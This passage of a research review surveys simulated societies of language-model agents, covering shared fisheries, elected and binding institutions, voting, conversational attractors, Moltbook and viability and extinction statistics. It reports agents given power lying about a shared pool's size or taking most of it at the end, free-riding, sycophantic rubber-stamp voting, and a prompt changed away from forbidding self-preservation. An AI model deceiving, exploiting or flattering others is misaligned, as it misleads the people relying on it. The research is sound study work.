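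GovSim's agents can complain about an agent that takes too much, but they cannot fine or expel it. They rarely complain, and only about 1 percent of their remarks in the 2024 runs excused or punished anyone's behavior. Later experiments gave the agents stronger institutions.

*Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (Faulkner, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) added an election to every round. Candidates with attitudes ranging from altruistic to competitive proposed policies, and the one with the most votes won. The winning policy was only advice, since each agent still chose its catch in private. Elected leadership increased survival time by 128.6 percent and a measure of the group's welfare by 55.4 percent.

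*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) made the rules binding. Agents write laws as short Python programs that can limit catches, impose penalties, move savings or expel a member. Software tests each proposal on a copy of the simulated world and shows voters a preview of its effects. A law that wins a majority then runs automatically every round. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round. An agent that falls short draws on its savings, and if these run out, it leaves the group for good, which Rehm treats as starvation.

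Rehm tested eight models, with five runs each, in three versions of the lake. The last two columns give the share of runs that lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving. Expulsion by law does not count as starvation.

| Lake's capacity | Sustainable catch | Need of five agents | Success without laws | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 throughout | 50 | 35 | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Falls to 65 | 32.5 | 35 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
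| Falls to 56 | 28 | 35 | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The improvement in the first row is promising but could be chance after adjusting for the number of comparisons (p = 0.21). In the baseline without laws, even models from 2025 and 2026 failed in nearly half the runs, though the lake could easily have fed everyone.

In the harshest version, the shrunken lake can feed exactly four agents. Across the three versions, agents passed only 1.6 percent of the bills whose preview named someone to be expelled, compared with 35.4 percent of bills setting catch limits. Many expulsion bills would also have removed too many agents. In the harshest version, 91 of the 118 that named members would have removed at least two.

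The form of the ballot strongly affected approval. In a separate experiment, Rehm put variants of one expulsion law to voters. The law won 8.3 percent approval when the removal was immediate and the preview named the victim, and 54.7 percent when the removal would happen in a later round and the preview showed no effects. Most voters in the deferred case mentioned the removal in their reasons, so they had noticed it.

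Success in the harshest version rose to 27.5 percent when the group started with a shared treasury of 100 units. The lake falls short of what five agents need by at most 7 units a round, so the treasury could cover the gap for the whole run, and ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members. Turning on extended reasoning produced the same success rate, but every group that succeeded this way had expelled someone. Letting one agent enact laws alone raised success to 15.0 percent, though the increase could be due to chance. Rehm did not test penalties on their own, so it is unclear how much they contribute.

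The timing of expulsions may also matter. All seven groups that first expelled someone in the first three rounds succeeded, compared with one of the six that waited until round 6 or later. This is consistent with shortfalls doubling, but healthier groups may also have passed rules sooner.

Agents that sustain a shared resource as equals can fail to do so when one of them has more power. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw on a pool of 120 dollars that doubles after each round. A boss chooses last, after seeing what the others took, but has the same limit of 30 dollars as the others. A king also chooses last and can take everything that remains. In another version, the king tells the others the size of the pool and may lie. The table gives the percentage of five runs that lasted 12 rounds.

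| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who may lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models that scored high among equals might still fail GovSim. Borah's agents also earn an equal share of whatever stays in the pool, so the group earns most by taking nothing. In GovSim, agents earn nothing from a fish until one of them catches it, so they give up more by holding back.

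### Cooperation, arithmetic or recall

A group that avoids depleting the lake's fish may have cooperated, calculated the sustainable catch correctly, or repeated the answer to a familiar textbook problem. The standard fishery cannot distinguish these explanations, because each can lead to a catch of 10 tons.

Piatti and colleagues tested the arithmetic separately, with 150 questions per skill and stocks between 10 and 100. Models that answered better also tended to sustain the resource longer. Yet a model that can calculate a sustainable catch does not always choose one. Llama-3-70B calculated the largest sustainable equal catch correctly every time in the fishery questions, but chose a sustainable amount only 4 percent of the time when asked how much it would catch. It emptied the lake in every run. With the number F in memory, it reached month 12 in every fishery run, but the same kind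 of hint did not help it at all on the pasture.

To test for recall, researchers can change the story while keeping the mathematics the same. GPT-4o's poor results with the pasture suggest that its success with the lake depended partly on the wording. Curvo and colleagues replaced the resource with trash that housemates must clear before the house becomes unlivable. Of the 11 models they tested in both settings, three always sustained the lake and eight always kept the house livable. The researchers suggest loss aversion, a tendency to work harder to avoid losses than to make gains, as an explanation. A simpler possibility is that models tend to name large amounts, which depletes the fish in one setting and clears the trash in the other. Translating the fishery prompt into Japanese, by contrast, hardly changed survival times.

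Changing the numbers tests more directly whether a model is relying on memory. On a lake that starts at 80 tons, an agent that has memorized "10 each" will overfish, while one that calculates will take 8 or less. Faulkner and colleagues drew the regrowth factor at random between 1 and 3 each round, and Rehm shrank the lake. But both changes also make survival harder, so a failure does not prove that a model was relying on memory.

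Cooperation is the hardest of the three to establish, because restraint in GovSim can also raise an agent's own long-run income. This may explain why findings on reasoning appear to conflict. Van Erven and colleagues found that reasoning-oriented training helps agents preserve a common resource, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* cites two 2025 studies in which stronger reasoning made models less cooperative. In one of them, reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where each player does best by letting the others contribute. Both results make sense if reasoning mainly helps an agent recognize its own interest.

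Giving one agent an advantage without changing the arithmetic is a better test of cooperation. GPT-5 sustained Borah's pool in every run when the agents were equals, but in no run when one of them was king. The pool regrew in the same way in both cases, so poor arithmetic is unlikely to explain the difference. Even when the pool survived under a king, the king did not necessarily cooperate. In the surviving runs that Borah plots for GPT-4o and o3, the king took little in the early rounds and a large share in the last one, when there was no later harvest to protect.

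## How can a society of agents survive and still stagnate?

A group of agents that manages its food well can still stagnate. Its members may repeat the same messages, drift toward one topic or opinion, approve whatever anyone proposes, or tell elaborate stories with no basis in the state of their world. Shaastra's *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026) gives a small example from the AI Village, a project in which 15 agents work on tasks and share a group chat. One agent appointed itself taskmaster and demanded status updates from the others every 30 seconds, which would have looked productive to anyone counting messages.

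### Votes, relationships and tools in Emergence World

Akkil and colleagues also tracked votes, relationships, laws and inventions in Emergence World. The table covers the three worlds that still had living agents at the end.

| Indicator | Claude world | Gemini world | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents alive at the end | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Share of votes in favor | 98% | between 55% and 85% | near 55% |
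| Relationships declared (of 90 possible) | 32 | 43 | 34 |
| Relationship types used (of 20) | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Simpson's diversity index | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 15 |
| New tools | 1 (6 uses) | 0 | 1 (3 uses) |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 360 |

The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and only about seven of those votes were against. Akkil and colleagues consider 55 to 85 percent approval healthy and anything higher a rubber stamp. Every agent was instructed in its prompt to weigh the pros and cons and not "simply vote 'for' everything", and one of the ten agents was assigned to provoke disagreement.

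The voting rules hide some opposition. A proposal passed automatically once 70 percent of agents had voted for it, including the proposer, so six more votes were enough and the remaining agents never had to take a position. This can't explain much of the 98 percent approval, though. If one of the nine other agents had opposed each proposal, and all had voted in random order, approval would have been about 90 percent. Incentives may matter more, because getting a proposal accepted raised an agent's influence, one of four needs it had to keep up. Agents therefore had a reason to back one another's proposals in the hope of support for their own.

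The Claude agents' agreement mostly produced text. They added articles on subjects such as a tax on inaction and a rule that public claims must be testable, but they added only one new tool, which ran six times. The tool counts were similar across the three worlds and may reflect the approval process more than a lack of ideas, because a new tool needed a successful vote, working code, a review by another agent and a final check. The number of posts also doesn't show whether the Claude agents had run out of things to say, since it measures volume and not content.

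Relationships give a better view of variety. Agents could label their ties to one another with any of 20 types, such as collaborator or rival. Simpson's diversity index measures how evenly the ties are spread over the types:

D = 1 − Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of ties with label i, and D is the probability that two ties drawn at random with replacement have different labels. Suppose a group has ten ties, of which five are between collaborators, three between friends and two between rivals. The squares of the shares add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38, so D is 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. With eight collaborator ties, one friend tie and one rival tie, D drops to 0.34, although the group still uses three labels.

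The index D is easier to interpret when converted to 1/(1 − D), the number of equally common types that would give the same D. That number is 2.9 for the Claude world, 3.1 for the Gemini world and 5.3 for the mixed world. The Gemini agents used almost twice as many labels as the Claude agents, but they used most of them so rarely that their relationships were hardly more varied. More variety does not necessarily mean a healthier society, because feuds add labels just as friendships do. The mixed world had the most varied relationships and lost seven of its ten agents.

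Akkil and colleagues labeled the Gemini world a "shared hallucination" because its agents kept up elaborate narratives that nothing in the world's records supported, although its votes make it look like the healthiest of the three. The researchers assigned such labels by hand, so this one rests on their judgment. A more concrete case comes from the mixed world, whose survivors wrote a letter welcoming a new agent, Lux, that they never met. The town hall's records wrongly listed the proposal to create Lux as implemented, and the survivors had little reason to doubt the records. They also wrote a welcome protocol and argued that Lux's arrival would make their group more resistant to faults. The world's one new tool, lux_v107_audit, bears Lux's name.

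### Chains of retelling

Emergence World shows symptoms of stagnation, but too much happens there at once to isolate a mechanism. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) studied a much simpler situation. In each chain, a language model was told to rephrase a text written by a person, take inspiration from it or continue it. The model passed the result to a fresh copy of itself with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. There were 1,800 chains, five for each combination of six models, three instructions and 20 starting texts.

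The researchers scored the texts for toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length, then fitted a straight line that predicts a text's final score from its initial score:

final = I + s × initial

If the slope s lies between −1 and 1, running one chain after another moves the score toward a fixed value, I/(1 − s). Perez and colleagues call this value the position of an attractor, a state that a process approaches from many different starting points. The attractor's strength is 1 − s. Suppose I is 30 and s is 0.4, which puts the attractor at 50. A text that starts at 100 scores 70 after one chain, 58 after two and 53.2 after three, while a text that starts at 0 scores 30, 42 and 46.8.

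Looser instructions produced stronger attractors, with "continue" producing the strongest and "rephrase" the weakest. Toxicity quickly fell to almost zero. Results after the first step sometimes poorly predicted those later in the chain. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's text was less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but more toxic by the ninth.

These models are old now, and the strength measure is flawed because a slope near zero shows that the ending does not depend on the beginning, but the endings may still differ widely. With two of the Llama models, positivity split into two clusters, which a single attractor describes badly. The four scores also ignore subject matter, and two equally long and positive texts can be about different things.

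### Copies in conversation

Conversations between two copies of one model can narrow much further. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 covers 200 conversations of 30 turns between two copies, started with minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the copies soon turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, on average 96 times. The copies then moved on to profuse gratitude and spiritual language, and by turn 30 many were exchanging emoji (one transcript contains 2,725 spiral emoji) or near-empty messages.

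When the copies could end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually before the spiritual phase. So part of the repetition came from the set-up, which kept two agents talking after they had finished. Simulated societies often do something similar by calling on every agent at every time step, even if it has nothing left to do.

Training changes have evidently altered the subjects that newer Claude models settle on, but not the tendency to go in circles. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topic for each model. It was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72 percent of conversations), the conversation itself for Haiku 4.5 (about 50 percent), and performativity, roughly the question of whether one's words are sincere or an act, for Opus 4.6 (about 46 percent). The figure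 for consciousness in Opus 4 is only about 35 percent here, presumably because the summary counts each conversation's main topic, not every topic that came up. According to *Section 7* of the same summary, 55 percent of Mythos Preview's conversations with itself ended in circular discussion of their inability to end.

In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) looked for the same pattern in models from several companies. Two copies of a model argued opposite sides of one of 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. The researchers converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracted the average for the topic, which left mostly the manner of talking. Debates by different models started out similar and diverged, while repeated runs of the same model ended up similar. Different models also diverged when they weren't assigned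 sides.

Ko and Geiping also cite separation scores above one for every model as evidence that these end regions are distinct, but the score can't fall below one. It divides the average squared distance between two models' endpoints by the spread of one model's endpoints, so two models with identical sets of endpoints would score 2. Four of the eight models scored less than that. The differences in conversational habits are more convincing. Another language model rated how much the debaters agreed, from 0 to 1, and gave Nemotron 0.837 and Grok 4.1 only 0.123, although every debate included an opponent.

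### Why the talk narrows

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they start out likely to write the same things, which researchers call a shared prior. Suzuki and Arita (2025) ran into this in *Evolutionary Ecology of Words*, where each agent carries the name of an animal. When two agents meet, a language model decides which animal is stronger, and the loser adopts the winner's word. Words also mutate occasionally. When the researchers asked the model for a single variation on a word, it tended to give the same one every time, so they had to ask for ten and pick one at random.

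A shared prior would make agents alike, but they would become increasingly extreme only if their outputs were fed back to them as inputs. If each reply were 5 percent more enthusiastic than the message before it, enthusiasm would more than quadruple in 30 turns. Ko and Geiping cite this kind of amplification as a possible explanation of Claude's spiritual conversations. They also cite work by Wang and colleagues, in which repeated paraphrasing ended in a loop between two versions of a text. Actions can spread this way too. Deepak Akkil told Shaastra that agents in Emergence World tend to hug others within an hour of being hugged, and that crimes spread similarly.

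The prompt also fills with the agents' own messages. A ten-word instruction makes up about 5 percent of the prompt when a single 200-word message follows it, but less than 0.2 percent after 29 such messages. Any news of the outside world or reminder of the original goal is then a small addition to a long record of old messages. It is uncertain how much this matters, because a longer conversation also allows more rounds of amplification. Researchers could separate the two effects by deleting older messages as the conversation goes on.

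Training may add a habit of agreeing. Developers adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, and a model can earn good ratings by agreeing with the rater. Ko and Geiping note that researchers generally attribute sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the other speaker, to this stage of training. Two sycophantic agents rarely raise objections that would change the direction of their conversation. But Grok's low agreement score shows that not all models have this habit. Perez and colleagues also compared two models before and after fine-tuning, and found that it strengthened the pull toward low toxicity but weakened the pull toward a particular level of difficulty.

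### Moltbook, where agents hardly influence one another

If these causes worked the same way everywhere, agents on a large forum should all end up discussing one topic. Moltbook is a forum like Reddit where AI agents post, comment and vote. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) puts Moltbook's reported sign-ups at more than 1.5 million by February 2, 2026, and warns that the platform's novelty and speed make its data hard to interpret.

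Early posts on Moltbook were formulaic. Holtz (2026), in *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph*, analyzed the platform's first three and a half days, covering 6,159 agents and 13,875 posts. In ordinary English, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, so the tenth most common word appears about a tenth as often as the most common. On Moltbook, frequency was proportional to 1 divided by rank to the power of 1.70, so the tenth word would appear only about a fiftieth as often. Language about identity occurred in 68.1 percent of unique messages.

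The forum did not keep narrowing, though. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared the meaning of posts from day to day. The average post soon stopped changing, but individual posts remained unlike one another. Each post's similarity to its ten nearest neighbors rose for about three days and then leveled off. Old phrases kept disappearing and new ones appearing. The stable average means little, since averaging tens of thousands of posts a day smooths out almost any change. The lasting differences between posts are better evidence that the forum did not converge on one topic.

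Li and colleagues then looked for signs that agents learned from one another. They split each agent's posts into blocks of ten and checked whether the next block resembled the agent's popular posts more than its unpopular ones. It did not, and the results looked the same when they shuffled the scores at random. They also compared the 20 posts before and after an agent commented on someone else's post, and found no movement toward that post. No lasting group of leaders formed either. Li and colleagues call this "interaction without influence". Similarly, *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) cites a study by Williams and Ferdinand in which nearly all active agents became connected within a day but returned one another's attention far less than people on Reddit or Bluesky do.

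A population can stagnate because its agents influence each other too much or too little. Two copies of a model in a closed conversation influence each other so strongly that they lose all variety. The agents on Moltbook keep their variety because they barely respond to one another, but this also means they rarely build on what others write. The agents' setup may explain part of the Moltbook result. An agent with fixed weights can adapt to votes only if its harness puts the scores into its prompt, and a comment on one post is soon a tiny part of what an active agent has read. People also set up these agents and can change their instructions, which adds variety that the society did not produce.

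### Do mixed models, sparse contact or outside input help?

Mixing models added variety in Emergence World, where the mixed population had the most relationship types and the most divided votes. But this was a single run, and the divided votes also made it harder to pass anything. Ko and Geiping tested mixing more systematically, using 17 pairs of different models. On average, the final messages of a mixed pair were 23.6 percent closer together than those of the same two models when each debated itself. The messages of GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano were 68.0 percent closer, while those of Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash were no closer. Models also differed in how much they influenced each other, with Claude Haiku changing least and drawing its partners into talking about the conversation itself.

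Some of the 23.6 percent probably comes from how the comparison was set up, because the two messages of a mixed pair belong to one conversation and respond to the same arguments, while the messages from self-debates belong to two separate ones. Even if the whole figure is accepted, most of the difference between models remains after 20 turns. That difference might not last through 15 days of contact, particularly if one model is as resistant as Claude Haiku and the others yield to it.

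Some indirect evidence suggests that sparse contact helps a society avoid stagnation. In Suzuki and Arita's small world, 80 agents shared 256 cells for 300 steps, and one animal species or a few closely related ones usually took over, sometimes very early. In a larger run, 200 agents shared 8,100 cells for 2,000 steps and produced 3,704 species names, and the leading species held only 20 to 40 percent of the population for most of the run. The larger world was about twelve times less crowded, which slows the spread of a winning word, but it also had more agents and more time, so the difference can't be attributed to contact alone. Suzuki and Arita also cite an experiment by Nisioti and colleagues in which groups of agents combined objects to create new ones. Changing who could see whose results helped the groups make more creative products. This suggests that agents benefit from periods apart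 as long as they meet again, whereas the agents on Moltbook never really meet.

Outside input alone does not seem to prevent stagnation. All five populations in Emergence World had live weather, news and internet access, and the Claude agents still approved nearly everything. The platform allows a run with these feeds switched off, which would show whether they made any difference. Giving agents a definite task looks more promising. In Anthropic's automated safety tests, where Claude Opus 4 had a specific task or role, it entered the spiritual state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of interactions, far less often than in open conversation. The model was not simply talking to a copy of itself in these tests, so the task may not explain the whole difference. But Perez and colleagues varied the instruction alone and also found that tighter instructions weaken the pull.

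### When convergence is coordination

Agents can become alike without stagnating, because convergence may be useful, as it is when people share a language or drive on the same side of the road. *Searching for Structure* (2024) describes an experiment in which two language models had to communicate about colored shapes in an invented language that began as random syllables. They communicated successfully, and the words slowly became more regular. The researchers then added generations, in which new learners saw only part of the previous generation's vocabulary. In one vocabulary from the paper, words for two items end in "pepi" and words for three items end in "pitite", so a learner could guess words it had never seen.

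The same vocabulary shows that such regularity can make words less precise. The word "ginupepi" stands for two copies of one shape in orange, green or blue, so a listener cannot tell the colors apart. This is a loss only if the agents need to distinguish colors. To find out whether they do, one has to test whether the listener picks the right object, because the vocabulary alone doesn't show it.

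Opinions can also converge for good reasons. Ko and Geiping cite work by Chuang and colleagues in which simulated agents tended toward a consensus that matched the scientific evidence. The agents may not have needed the discussion to reach it, because they all learned the same facts in training. Asking the same agents for their views in isolation would test this, since the discussion contributed nothing if they give the same answer alone.

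For arbitrary conventions, comparing independent groups is more informative. Groups that coordinate should agree internally but often differ from one another, as countries do about which side of the road to drive on. If every group arrives at the same choice, it probably came from the model's prior. Claude Opus 4's conversations fit this pattern, since 200 separate pairs reached nearly the same outcome.

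Coordination should also respond to change. A group with a useful convention ought to do better at a shared task than one without it, and to give up the convention when it no longer helps. Researchers could easily test the Claude world's votes by adding proposals that are plainly harmful or that contradict laws the agents have just passed. Language model agents can vote no, as those in Rehm's fishery did on almost every bill that would have expelled a named member. If the Claude agents rejected the planted proposals, their 98 percent approval rate would suggest that they draft sensible laws and settle disputes before voting. If they approved them at the usual rate, it would mean that their votes no longer distinguished good proposals from bad ones.

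## How can we tell whether a population is able to keep going?

Counting the living agents shows that a population has survived so far, but not whether it can continue. Two groups of ten can look identical on a given day even though one has food within reach and the other is too far from food to reach it alive. Theorists of living systems have exact terms for this difference. Researchers can afford only a few runs, so they need statistical methods to estimate how long a population will last.

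### Staying within limits

In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby defined survival as keeping all of an animal's "essential variables" within their limits. Blood pressure is an essential variable because a man soon dies if his drops from 120 to 30, whereas cutting his hair from four inches to one changes nothing important. To find a species' essential variables, Ashby proposed starting its members from many different states and observing which changes fade and which grow until the animal breaks down.

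The same experiment works on simulated agents. An agent in TerraLingua will probably behave much as before if a researcher renames it, but not if the researcher takes away its energy. A population has essential variables of its own, above all the number of agents, their ages and the food supply.

The mathematician Jean-Pierre Aubin began to build a general theory of such limits in 1976. Aubin, Bayen and Saint-Pierre (2011), in *Viability Theory*, describe a system by its state x, a set K of acceptable states, and the courses it could take from each state. The viability kernel is the set of states from which survival remains possible:

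Viab(K) = {x in K : at least one course from x stays in K forever}

A stricter set, the invariance kernel, contains only the states from which every course stays in K.

Suppose an agent walks along a corridor toward a food source that never runs out. Each step costs one unit of energy, reaching the source restores 20, and the agent dies if its energy reaches zero anywhere else. The kernel then consists of the states in which the agent has at least as many units of energy as steps to go. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (2018) describes a way to compute such a kernel by repeatedly removing states. The method starts with every state in which the agent is alive. The first round removes the states from which every move leads to death, such as one unit of energy with two steps to go. Each later round removes the states from which every move leads to a state already removed, such as two units with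 three steps to go, until there are none left to remove. An agent with 10 units and 12 steps to go can keep walking for a while, but it will die whatever it does, so its state is removed in the tenth round.

The states left after k rounds are those from which the agent can last at least k steps. *Ecosystem Viable Yields* (2011) calls this set the viability kernel until time k. It contains the true kernel but may be larger. A simulation with a time limit can at best show that its starting state belongs to the kernel until that time, not that it belongs to the true kernel.

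Emergence World illustrates the difference between the two kernels. All its single-model worlds began from the same state. The Claude and Gemini agents survived for 15 days, while the GPT-5-mini agents all died. The starting state was therefore inside the 15-day viability kernel, because survival was possible, but outside the 15-day invariance kernel, because survival was not guaranteed. If the agents in every world had died, we could not have told whether they had chosen badly or whether survival was impossible.

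Chance makes these definitions harder to apply. Food in TerraLingua can spoil at any time step, so all of it could spoil throughout a long period. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* (2017) defines a robust kernel, which contains only states from which a single strategy keeps the system within its constraints in every scenario. If the scenarios include such a period, no TerraLingua population is robustly viable. In worlds like this, it is more useful to ask how likely a population is to survive.

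### Alive but past saving

A single boundary between life and death leaves no room for failures that can be reversed. Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, address this with a model of a very simple cell. A is the concentration of chemicals that make more of themselves, and F is the concentration of food. With the constants filled in, A changes at the rate

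dA/dt = −0.075A³ + 0.5FA² − A

The middle term is growth from food, and the other two are losses. When F is 1.4, a cell that starts with A above 1.76 settles at A = 7.57, while one that starts below 1.76 dwindles to nothing. When F stays below about 1.09, every cell dwindles, however large it starts.

Barandiaran and Egbert divide the living states into three regions. A viable cell stays alive if its surroundings don't change. A precarious cell is heading for death but can recover if its food supply improves. A terminal cell is still alive, but its food supply cannot improve fast enough to save it. For example, a cell with A at 5 and F at 1 is shrinking. Raising F to 1.4 saves it if this happens before A falls to 1.76.

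These terms also apply to agents. The walker with 10 units of energy and 12 steps to go is terminal if it is alone, but only precarious if a neighbor could give it two units in time. A fishing group that has overfished its lake may still recover by cutting its catch. A TerraLingua population in which nobody is having children can look healthy for up to 100 steps, and it only needs to change its behavior to survive. In the mixed world of Emergence World, the expected newcomer never appeared, so the number of survivors could stay at three or fall, but there was no evidence yet that it could rise.

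In most simulations, programmers set the limits of survival. In TerraLingua and Emergence World, they could change an agent's limits by editing one line. No one imposes such limits on a glider in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, and a glider is a small pattern that travels across it by constantly re-forming. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, Randall Beer sorted the possible disturbances to a glider into those that destroy it and those that don't. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, by Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, goes further and derives the conditions for the glider's survival from the way it maintains itself.

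### Six agents with bills to pay

The limit is closer to a real one when agents have to pay for their own computing. In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) gave six agents internet access, long-term memory and a budget that shrank with every call to a language model. An agent that used up its budget would count as dead. The agents had no assigned tasks. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a local Gemma model. The paper covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

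None of the agents earned enough to support itself. The starting balance of $600 ran out, and from May 9 the researchers kept the agents alive with a basic income of $15 a day. Around day 79, an agent called sami published a collection of its essays, and on day 85 a stranger bought a copy for $5. This was the first money any of the agents had earned on its own, and it equaled eight hours of basic income.

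The cost of staying alive depended heavily on how often the harness woke the agent. At first it did so every five minutes, even at night. Each waking cost a few cents, and the agent spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let agents set it themselves.

In late April, the researchers also changed the prompt. The platform's default text had described the agent as a personal assistant and told it not to pursue self-preservation. They replaced this with a description of the agents as artificial life. The number of messages that agents sent without a recent prompt from anyone else then rose steeply, but Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the agents' own development from the effect of the new description. The extra activity did not earn the agents a living. Between early April and mid-May,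 the agents' independent writing also came to differ more from one agent to the next, although their conversations stayed alike. A society can evidently become more active and more varied while it still depends on someone else's money.

Masumori and colleagues say the agents failed to earn money because they were not yet good at sustained work of their own choosing, and because the internet offers them few ways to earn it, since many sites require a phone number or a test that the user is human. In Aubin's terms, either the agents missed a course of action that would have let them survive, or no such course existed because their state lay outside the viability kernel. We cannot tell which from this run, because the researchers kept changing the system and helping with accounts and repairs. One could test this by giving a skilled person the same budget and restrictions. If the person also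 ran out of money, the agents' abilities would be an unlikely explanation for their failure.

### Births, deaths and luck

OpenLife's agents do not age, so each could in principle last indefinitely. In TerraLingua, agents die of old age, so the population needs births to persist.

The simplest model of this is a branching process, in which every agent has a random number of children, independently of the others. Suppose the number follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of chance events, with an average of 1.2. About 30 percent of agents then have no child, 36 percent have one and 34 percent have more. Let q be the probability that the line descending from one founder eventually dies out. This happens if every child's line dies out, which has probability qᵏ for a founder with k children. Averaging over the possible numbers of children gives

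q = e^(m(q − 1))

where m is the average number of children. The solution can be found by starting at q = 0 and repeatedly putting the result back into the formula. For m = 1.2, this gives 0.30, 0.43, 0.51, 0.55 and so on, which are the probabilities that the line has ended by each successive generation. They approach 0.69.

A single founder's line has a 0.69 probability of dying out, even though agents more than replace themselves on average. A population with 20 founders dies out only if all 20 lines do, which has a probability of 0.69²⁰, or about 0.0006.

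| Average children per agent | One line dies out | All 20 lines die out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | certain | certain |
| 1.05 | 91% | 14% |
| 1.1 | 82% | 2% |
| 1.2 | 69% | 0.05% |

If agents have an average of 0.9 children each, 20 founders have about 18 children and 16 grandchildren, and the expected total is 20/(1 − 0.9) = 200 agents, including the founders. Extinction is certain, but it can take a long time. Half of such populations are still alive after 17 generations, and about 14 percent are alive after 30, the fewest in which a TerraLingua population can reach its cap of 3,000 steps. A population can therefore reach the cap even if its birth rate is too low to sustain it. The creativity runs had a much lower rate, about 0.018 births per agent. At that rate, the expected total for 20 founders is 20.4 agents, and most populations have one child or none before dying out.

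The figure of 0.0005 is too optimistic for real agent worlds because it assumes that births follow a Poisson distribution and that the 20 lines die out independently. Births may be less evenly spread, for instance if only agents near a rich patch of food can have children. If a fifth of agents have six children each and the rest have none, the average is still 1.2, but the chance that all 20 lines die out rises to about 22 percent. The lines also share their food, so one bad season can end many of them together. If the lines always survived or died out together, the probability would be 0.69, the same as for a single line. A researcher using this model therefore needs the whole distribution of births per agent and some evidence on how often neighboring lines die out at the same time.

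### Time to extinction

In the branching process, a successful population can grow without limit, which is how some populations escape extinction forever. A real simulation has a finite grid and food supply, and usually a finite computing budget. If the population can never exceed some maximum, and in every generation there is at least a small probability p > 0 that no agent leaves children, then the chance of lasting n generations is at most (1 − p)ⁿ. This bound shrinks toward zero as n grows, so extinction is eventually certain, however well the agents manage.

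A population that faces the same risk of extinction in every generation will eventually die out, but its expected time to extinction still shows how fragile it is. If the risk is 1 percent per generation, a population lasts 100 generations on average. If the risk is 0.01 percent, it lasts 10,000 generations on average, and hardly anyone would run a simulation long enough to see it die out.

Population size has a large effect on this time. If the number of children per agent follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, each agent has a 37 percent chance of having none. The chance that no agent has a child is about 1 in 150 with five agents and about 1 in 500 million with 20. The true risk of extinction is higher, because populations also die out by shrinking over several generations. Even so, in standard models the expected time to extinction grows roughly exponentially with the population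 a world can support, as long as agents more than replace themselves when numbers are low. This is a reason to be careful with results from worlds of five or ten agents, since the same behavior might sustain a group of a hundred for a very long time.

### Runs that stop before the population does

Researchers estimating time to extinction have to account for runs that end while agents are still alive. Statisticians call such a run censored, because the time of extinction is unknown. If a TerraLingua run ended at step 3,000 with agents still alive, the population might have died at step 3,001 or lasted another million steps.

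Suppose three of five runs die out at steps 400, 900 and 1,500, and the other two reach the cap of 3,000. The average is 1,760 steps, which is correct for time survived up to the cap but understates how long these populations last. If the two survivors had gone on to step 10,000, the average would have been 4,560.

A survival curve avoids the problem by showing the share of populations still alive at each time. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, multiplies the curve at every extinction by

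1 − d/n

where d is the number of populations that die out at that moment and n is the number that were still under observation just before. In the example, the curve drops to 0.8 at step 400, to 0.6 at step 900 and to 0.4 at step 1,500, then stays level until step 3,000. Half the populations are gone by step 1,500, an estimate that does not depend on what happens after the cap. Beyond step 3,000 the curve simply ends.

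*TerraLingua* reports average durations, which limit how many runs could have been cut off at the 3,000-step cap. The five core runs averaged 1,671.4 steps, or 8,357 in total. Three runs at the cap would total 9,000, so at most two reached it and at least three populations died out. By the same reasoning, at most three of the five populations with unreadable artifacts reached the cap. If some did, their average is a lower bound, and the real gap between the two conditions could be larger or smaller than reported.

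The method also assumes that the reason for stopping a run has nothing to do with how the population is doing. A fixed cap satisfies this assumption, but a spending limit may not, because every living agent costs money at every step. If researchers stop the largest populations first, they stop observing the healthiest ones, and the remaining runs make extinction look more likely than it is.

We can't learn much from five runs, even with a perfect method. If the true probability of collapse within the time limit is p, the chance of seeing no collapse in five independent runs is (1 − p)⁵, which falls to 5 percent when p is 0.45. So if none of the five runs collapses, the true collapse rate could still be as high as 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

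| Runs, none of which collapsed | Highest compatible collapse rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
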